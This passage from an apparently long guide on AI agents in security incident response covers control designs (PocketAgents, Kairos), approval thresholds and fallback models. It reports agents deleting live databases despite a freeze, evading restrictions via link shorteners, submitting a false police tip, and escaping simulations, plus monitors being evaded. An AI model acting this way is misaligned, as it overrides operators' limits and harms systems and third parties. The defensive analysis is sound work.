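In a similar case, a Claude Code agent deleted DataTalks.Club's live database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the developer, Grigorev, then added backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent. These measures help with mistakes made by either agents or people.

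*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how to turn such distinctions into rules. Software sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then refuses the most dangerous, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. This depends on sorting the actions correctly, and anyone who knew that PocketOS had backups, but not where they were, would have put the deletion in the wrong group.

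### Checking what the model proposes

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, describe a defence that keeps the model outside the trusted computing base. The model investigates an alert and proposes an action, and ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. Three files define each agent. A manifest lists the actions it may request and limits its queries, a prompt explains how to investigate, and a context file gives facts about the network, such as which services to expect. An alert then leads to an action as follows:

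1. A sensor raises the alert, and the software starts the agent meant for that kind of alert.
2. The model searches the telemetry with read-only queries. It can't run commands.
3. The model writes a report in a fixed format, which states whether it has confirmed an attack and names a target.
4. The software checks that the report has the required fields and that the manifest permits the action.
5. The software checks that the target appears in the telemetry the model received, which would catch an invented target.
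6. A separate program carries out the action, and the software records the result.

The prototype doesn't yet perform step 5 before acting. Barbieri and colleagues made that comparison after each run and found that every blocked target appeared in the telemetry and belonged to the attacker.

The test used a small simulated company network and an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. The only action available to the system was a network block. In 13 of 18 trials, the system blocked the attacker between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In those trials, the attacker got no further than one machine and stole no files. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two.

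In four of the five failures, the model wrote an analysis but didn't put a valid report in its final answer, so the software did nothing. Access control normally treats refusal as the safe choice, but refusing a containment step leaves the intruder free to continue. A team that uses this design should therefore have the software alert a person whenever it rejects a report.

The design assumes that the telemetry source, the checking software and the program that carries out the action are sound. The tests repeated the same attack and excluded forged logs and prompt injection. Every trial contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the system would block something harmless. Barbieri and colleagues warn that a block could affect a service that many machines share.

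Specifying the target precisely reduces that risk. In one trial, an address received ordinary monitoring data on one port (a numbered channel for network traffic) and the intruder's signals on another. The model specified the second port, so the block did not interrupt the monitoring.

### Holding back an action until someone approves it

A short list of permitted actions suits an agent that only blocks addresses, but not one that writes scripts and edits settings, because nobody can list every useful script in advance. *Kairos* runs the agent in a virtual machine and controls the file changes and network requests that leave it, whether they come from an approved tool or a script the agent has just written.

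Under the operator's policy, the monitor can release, refuse or hold an action. If it holds a file change, it applies the change to a copy that only the agent sees. If it holds a request, the agent gets a stand-in reply and keeps working. A stand-in won't work when the agent needs the real reply, so someone must decide on those requests immediately.

The policy allows an action if the values that control it, such as a destination or a command, came from a trusted source and the data is permitted to go to that destination. It blocks any action that an explicit rule forbids. A person or another model decides the remaining cases.

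Waiting lets the approver see an action's effects before deciding whether to allow it. In the paper's example, an agent follows an attacker's guide and installs a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Installing it looks like normal set-up work, so the monitor holds the change. The program then runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out a private key. The monitor refuses this request, and the approver discards the program before it reaches the real files.

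The paper reports a test of this with GPT-4.1 as both agent and approver on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking and other applications. With the monitor, the success rate of prompt-injection attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed rose from 82.7% to 85.1%. When the monitor refused every uncertain action instead of holding it, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini as the agent, attacks that another model had rewritten to get past the monitor succeeded 8.8% of the time.

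Holding actions makes an AI system less useful on longer tasks. In a set of open-ended tasks, those that continued after one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued after two or more kept 62%. An incident response could easily involve dozens of held actions.

*Kairos* can confine the agent only if its trusted computing base is sound and the agent has no other way out of the virtual machine. Its rule about trusted sources also assumes that the agent doesn't disguise where a value came from. The tests used simulated tools and had a model approve actions, so they don't show how the system would perform in a breach with a tired person approving them.

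The monitor can discard a file change it is holding, but it can't take back a request it has sent. During containment, for example, it can hold a request to disable an account, but the intruder can keep using the account until someone releases the request.

### A vital server made to look hostile

An intruder in a hospital's network might try to stop staff from logging in by making the login server appear to communicate with a known malicious address, so that the hospital's own defences cut the server off. An AI model reading the telemetry could then classify the server as compromised and propose isolating it.

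| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| The report has the required fields | The proposal passes |
| The manifest permits isolation | The proposal passes |
| The server appears in the telemetry | The proposal passes, because the attacker made sure that it would |
| The context file describes the server as vital | The model may take this into account or ignore it |
| The server's name came from a trusted source | The proposal passes if the agent also read the name in a trusted inventory |
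| A firewall's own records show the connection | The check catches forged log entries but not real traffic that the intruder caused |
| A rule in code requires approval to isolate vital servers | The software stops and asks a person |

The *PocketAgents* checks fail here because the action is permitted and the target is real. The trusted-source rule in *Kairos* also fails, because it compares values as text. The attacker's false trail misrepresents what the server did but uses its real name, which matches the name in the inventory.

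The hospital shouldn't forbid isolating the server altogether, because an intruder might have taken it over, and an intruder who learned of the rule could hide there. It can require approval from someone who knows the server and meanwhile let the system do something narrower, such as blocking only the suspicious outside address. Making the block expire after ten minutes unless someone renews it would also limit the damage. Barbieri and colleagues list time limits, exceptions for particular kinds of machine, and approval by several people among the features their prototype lacks. A cap on isolations per hour would help too, since an attacker could otherwise get the system to cut off 200 laptops one by one.

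### When to act without waiting for approval

On 11 July, the intruder at Hugging Face averaged more than five actions a minute. If a responder needed 15 minutes to answer an alert, an intruder working at that rate could take another 80 actions.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the proposal is to be right and on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the proposal is right, *D* the harm from delaying a correct action, and *W* the harm from a wrong action before someone reverses it. If the approver would always decide correctly, acting at once is better when

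p > W / (W + D)

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop loses two hours of work, and delay in isolating an infected one loses 40. Isolating the laptop immediately is then better if the proposal to do so has more than about a 5% chance of being right. If wrongly isolating the login server loses 2,000 hours of work, and delay in isolating it when it is infected loses 500, the proposal needs to be more than 80% likely to be right.

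A team can estimate *p* by having the system propose actions for a few weeks without carrying them out, then calculating the share that were right. The estimate will be too high if an attacker deliberately makes healthy servers look infected during a real incident.

The formula makes waiting look better than it is, because real approvers make mistakes, as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm to live systems that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

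Rules written in advance help only if they decide whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who reviewed every action let through about 40% of those seven, while people who first wrote standing rules let through about 60%, mostly by approving actions when prompted. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. A response plan that refers every action to the incident lead has the same weakness.

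The wording of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. For the login server, a useful request would state that all staff will lose access, that reconnection takes two minutes, and that the firewall has no record of the suspicious connection.

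### Agents that work around restrictions

Refusing one action may not stop an agent from reaching the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. This is useful if a tool is broken, but dangerous if the restriction was protecting something.

A restriction also has to remove the agent's ability to act. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". The freeze was meant to prevent changes to live systems, but the agent still had the access it needed to make them.

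Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real systems, some of them US government websites. Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

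Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented sighting through a police tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of prohibitions allows any action its writer forgot to include, whereas a list of permitted actions, like the manifest in *PocketAgents*, would have blocked the form unless somebody had added it.

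A check written in ordinary code may not detect that a short link leads somewhere else if it reads only the address in the request. Similarly, a rule against deleting logs may not stop an agent from shortening how long the system keeps them, which would delete them a few hours later. A team should therefore write rules about results as well as commands, and give the agent an account that can't change log settings.

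A team that practises containment with an AI agent should use credentials that don't work on live systems, in case a configuration error connects the practice network to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

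### Rebuilding from known-good sources

Once a team has isolated a server, the intruder can usually do little more with it. People still need the server back, but seconds no longer matter, so there is less reason to let an agent act alone. To rebuild the hospital's login server, the team would take these steps:

1. Copy the old disk for investigators and start with an empty one.
2. Install the operating system from a file whose digest the team recorded before the intrusion.
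3. Apply settings from a saved copy that is also older than the intrusion.
4. Install the patch for the flaw that let the intruder in.
5. Restore data from a backup made before the intruder arrived.
6. Issue new credentials, using a machine the intruder never reached.

Known-good software predates the intrusion, so an installation file from March still contains the flaw that an intruder used in October. The patch for that flaw is newer than the team's records, so the team has to verify the supplier's signature on it and check for news of a breach at the supplier.

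To choose a backup, the team needs to know when the intruder arrived. If the intruder arrived on 1 May and the team found out on 9 May, the backup from 30 April is clean but lacks the latest records. The team can copy only those records from a later backup, leaving out its programs and settings, and compare them with another source in case the intruder changed them. But it is hard to prove that the intruder did nothing before 1 May, and if they arrived in April, the 30 April backup may be infected too.

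A model can write a script that performs these steps on 200 servers, but the script is a new component that nobody checked before the incident, so no known-good digest exists for it. The model may have read the attacker's text before writing the script. The script also runs with administrator rights on machines the team has just cleaned, and any mistake will affect all 200. For example, it might open remote access to make installation easier and never close it.

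Having the model adapt a script that the team tested before the breach is safer than having it write a new one. A reviewer can then read 20 changed lines instead of 600 new ones. The team should first run the adapted script on a spare server with no network connection. An ordinary program can list every file, account, scheduled task and network rule that changed, and a person can compare that list with one of intended changes written beforehand. If the model also writes the tests, they may share the script's errors. After the review, the team should record the script's digest to make sure every server runs the version it approved.

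### Before a server is reconnected

The rule that no compromised machine goes back into service needs stronger support than a model's report that a server looks clean. The team can check most of the conditions directly:

- **Programs:** Every file matches a digest from before the intrusion or a patch the team has verified.
- **Way in:** The intruder's original method fails when the team tries it on an isolated copy.
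- **Accounts:** The server has only approved accounts, and the old passwords and keys no longer work.
- **Automatic tasks:** Every program that starts by itself is on an approved list.
- **Logs:** The server sends its records to a machine where it can't alter or delete them.
- **Backups:** A test restoration works, and no credential on the server can delete the backups.
- **AI access:** The team has removed the permissions it gave the agent for the rebuilding.

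A model can suggest additions to this list, but a named person should approve reconnecting the rebuilt server. The team can then restore only the connections the server needs and watch for attempts to make others for a few days before restoring the rest. It should keep the copy of the old disk for much longer, because investigators will need it to find out what they missed if the rebuilt server contacts the intruder's address again.

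## Working without the chosen model

A team can prepare a model, verify it and limit its permissions, and still be unable to use it during a breach. The team then needs a fallback that can do the same work and doesn't fail for the same reason. A second hosted model may not qualify if the organization reaches both models through the same gateway, since a faulty update to the gateway would cut off access to both.

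### Five ways to lose a model

An outage is the most familiar reason for losing access to a model, and a single outage can affect competing companies. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT for hours and reportedly affected Claude too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A team that kept Claude in reserve for a ChatGPT outage could have lost access to both.

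A working model may also refuse the task, as the hosted models did at Hugging Face, or the provider may suspend the account. In April 2026, a company complained that Anthropic had cut off its more than 60 Claude accounts without explanation and that it could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive, Tom's Hardware reports. In a case closer to incident response, OpenAI suspended a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works), according to the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin. OpenAI apologized and restored the account after 11 days. Responders routinely reverse-engineer malware, and most couldn't wait 11 days to regain access.

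Sometimes a team has to stop using a model that still runs because the team suspects the model or the software around it. OpenAI did this in July 2026 when it shut down a whole family of research models after the Hugging Face breach.

A government can also take a model away. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. An American hospital using them would have lost access too, even if it had been approved as a verified defender. Anthropic's other models kept working.

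Major news outlets support this account. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. The models were therefore unavailable for more than 18 days and came back less than two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

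### Possible limits on Chinese models

The developer of an open-weight model can't suddenly withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, but a government can still restrict their use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that US officials considered procurement limits and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department had also examined putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist.

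By 20 November, officials had not restricted American companies' use of Chinese models. They were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose that use, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). An American team could therefore still keep GLM 5.2 as its fallback, though a government contractor has reason to also prepare another model.

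A ban on Chinese models would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 to defend itself, as Sherman argues, but it would still have left American open-weight models. Reuters lists some from Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI. Nobody has published a test of how well these would have handled the same log, so it is hard to estimate how much a ban would have weakened the company's defense.

### Choices that fail together

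Whether something is a fallback depends on what has gone wrong. The table compares common choices with five causes of failure.

| Choice | Provider outage | Refusal | Suspended account | Intruder in the company login system | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hosted model, another cloud region | Helps with regional faults | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Another model from the same provider | Often no help | May help | No help | No help | Helped in June 2026 |
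| Second provider, same gateway and login | Helps unless they share a supplier | May help | Helps | No help | Usually helps |
| Second provider, separate account and clean laptop | Helps unless they share a supplier | May help | Helps | Helps | Usually helps |
| Open-weight model on an offline machine | Helps | Usually helps | Helps | Helps | Helps if using it is still legal |
| People with forensic tools | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

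Suppose two hosted models are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If the team reaches both through a login system that is itself down 0.5% of the time, it loses both for at least 44 hours a year. The shared login is an even greater weakness during a breach, because an intruder who controls it can lock the team out of everything behind it.

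A second cloud region helps when a fault is limited to one region, as two faults at Microsoft show. On 29 September 2026, a routine software change in its Sweden Central region overloaded a service that looks up account details. This disrupted OpenAI's models and others there for about six hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). A team with the same model in another region could probably have kept working. The next day, an update that Microsoft had paused resumed in more than 30 regions within a short time, and some customers lost the connection between their own networks and the cloud.

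Those connections had spare gateways, but the spares failed for the same reason. Microsoft's software marked a restarted gateway as healthy before it had recovered its settings, so the update moved on to the spare. Neither gateway could then fetch its settings from the overloaded control service. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways fell back on the last working settings in their own storage, which they could load without the control service, and reconnected.

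An organization that buys its AI assistant, security tools and chat system from one company can lose them all at once. On 12 November 2026, an outage disrupted Microsoft's email, Teams chat, Copilot assistant, Defender security software and Intune device management. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect in the servers that handle its email traffic. The defect took effect when planned maintenance, redirected Teams traffic and peak demand coincided.

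Microsoft's AI assistants and security tools had failed together before. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* lists Copilot for Security, parts of Microsoft's login system and its threat intelligence service among the products affected in October 2025. The Stack reports that an accidental configuration change caused the outage. Messageware, which sells email security products, describes an outage on 31 August 2026 that affected Copilot, Defender and Teams and took about 48 hours to fix fully. Microsoft traced it to an authentication problem.

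### The outages of November 2026

The Microsoft outage was one of several that month. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the stated causes. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded US flights for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for payment delays on the 16th, and Apple blamed an internal update for disruptions on the 17th. The same day, an NSA network for classified information went down during scheduled maintenance. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

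Outages and breaches may often coincide, because a serious flaw gives intruders a way in and also makes organizations patch in a hurry, which can break their systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's network failed because some systems did not restart properly after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. A team shouldn't assume that its AI provider will be working normally during the weeks when the team is most likely to need help.

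An outage can also look like an attack. In the Cloudflare case, an oversized configuration file made traffic-handling software crash. Until the fault spread to the whole database, the system produced some good files and some bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Prince (2025) recounts in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, had coincidentally gone down too. Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings unless they already had a session open.

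A responder who loses access to a model during a breach may not be able to tell whether the intruder caused it. If the fallback is out of the intruder's reach, the team can switch first and investigate the cause later.

### What goes in a fallback kit

A kit should let a few people start work in a room with electricity but no company network. It could contain:

- two open-weight models, one large and one small, with their serving software and drivers, and printed digests to check them against
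- a computer with its own local accounts, which has never joined the company login system or VPN
- ordinary forensic programs on read-only media, and blank disks for copies of evidence
- an old incident with its logs and known answers, to test whether the model still works properly
- an offline copy of the network map, the list of machines and the digests of backups
- phones and messaging accounts that don't depend on company email, with the team's numbers on paper
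- login details for a second hosted provider, in a sealed envelope, under an account that doesn't use the company login
- printed instructions for starting the model, collecting evidence and reaching the people who can authorize a shutdown

The instructions should also specify what evidence may leave the organization. LaPorte (2026), in *Your Incident Response Plan Has a Dependency You Never Approved*, points out that an analyst under pressure often makes this decision by pasting a log full of credentials into a hosted model. LaPorte wants the organization's leaders to write the rule in advance and name who can make exceptions.

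Someone has to maintain the kit by replacing dead batteries and outdated phone numbers, and by recording new digests whenever the team updates the model. If the hosted account uses short-lived keys, the envelope should include instructions for issuing a new key from a clean machine.

### How much hardware the model needs

The computer's memory determines which model it can run. The computer needs enough memory for the model's weights, plus more for the text the model is processing.

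| Model | Two bytes per parameter | Half a byte per parameter | Hardware for the compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 (753 billion parameters) | 1,500 GB | 380 GB | A server with eight 80 GB accelerators |
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 14 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |
| 14 billion parameters | 28 GB | 7 GB | A laptop with a 12 GB graphics card |

Five 80 GB accelerators would barely hold the compressed GLM 5.2, leaving little room for logs. Eight would leave about 260 GB free. A hospital that can't afford such a server could share one with its neighbours, as long as the shared machine doesn't accept any member's company logins.

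Speed also matters. If each of 17,000 log events is 100 tokens long, the whole log is 1.7 million tokens. A machine that reads 500 tokens a second takes almost an hour to read it once, and one that reads 50 takes more than nine hours. An agent that rereads parts of the log will take longer.

A small model can write database queries, explain short scripts, draft reports and suggest what to examine first. Hammar and colleagues' small model beat much larger ones at planning a response, the task it was trained for. But Breitinger and colleagues found that small models are easier to mislead with planted notes. A team should therefore use a small model mainly for work that a person can check quickly, and should not let it decide which evidence people can skip.

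### People with ordinary tools

If no model is usable, the team can still work as investigators did before language models, with programs that copy disks, search text, sort events by time and compare files. Many of these programs are as fast as ever.

| Task | Without a model |
|---|---|
| Copy a disk or a machine's memory | No slower |
| Compare files with known-good digests | No slower |
| Search logs for a known address or account | Slightly slower, since someone has to write the query |
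| Build a timeline from several logs | Hours to days |
| Work out what a disguised program does | Often days, and it takes a specialist |
| Read a very large amount of unstructured text | Unrealistic |

At ten seconds per event, one analyst can skim Hugging Face's 17,000 events in about 47 hours, and six can do it in one eight-hour day. Ten analysts could skim about 86,000 events in three days. The 16.4 million records in *APTInvestBench* would take one person about 22 working years.

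Investigators filter large logs. If a search for unusual logins and programs reduces 16.4 million records to 16,400, six people can read the result in a day. But the search finds only what somebody thought to look for. Filtering works even less well on long conversations or AI agents' transcripts, where the important passage may contain no distinctive word. This is why METR and Redwood's reviewers needed AI.

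A team that can't analyse everything can rebuild every machine the intruder might have reached and change every credential, instead of finding out which ones the intruder used. This causes more downtime, and the team may never learn what the intruder stole, but it depends much less on reading logs. The team should copy the disks before rebuilding so that it can investigate when a model is available again.

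### Rehearsing the switch

A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a made-up incident, can reveal a missing phone number but not a model that fails to start. LaPorte recommends having the team analyse real malicious code with its usual tools, because a cleaned-up sample may not trigger a refusal. At least one person should also have used the fallback under pressure.

A fuller rehearsal takes about half a day:

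1. The team starts analysing an old incident with its usual model.
2. After an hour, the organizer disables that model, the company login and the company chat without warning.
3. The team opens the kit, contacts its members by the separate phones and checks the model's digests.
4. It continues the investigation from its written notes, with the network cable unplugged.
5. After another hour, the organizer takes away the fallback model too, and people carry on with ordinary tools.
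6. The team compares its findings with the known answers and records how long each switch took.

The person who built the kit should watch without helping, since they may be on holiday when the breach happens. Unplugging the cable matters because some software won't start if it can't reach a licence server or a login page. A similar dependence prolonged Microsoft's outage in Sweden, where an automatic health check kept restarting servers that couldn't connect to a database, which left fewer to handle requests.

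The team also needs a rule for when to switch to the fallback. Microsoft's engineers took more than five hours to find a change that worked in Sweden, so a provider may be unable to estimate when its service will return. With a set limit, such as 20 minutes without a usable answer, the team doesn't have to debate whether to wait. Starting the fallback early has little downside, and the team can keep trying the usual model on another machine.

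The NIST recovery guidance by Nelson and colleagues, which is voluntary for private companies, doesn't require an AI fallback, but several of its recommendations apply to one. Its advice to check backups before restoring from them applies equally to a stored model that helps with the rebuilding. It also recommends confirming that restored systems are sound and using exercises, including some with suppliers, to improve the plan.

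The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most European financial firms to test their response and recovery plans at least once a year, and the tests must include cyberattacks and a switch to backup systems. Firms that restore data on their own systems must keep those systems physically and logically separate from the source. A bank whose plan depends on a hosted model could add the loss of that model to its yearly test.
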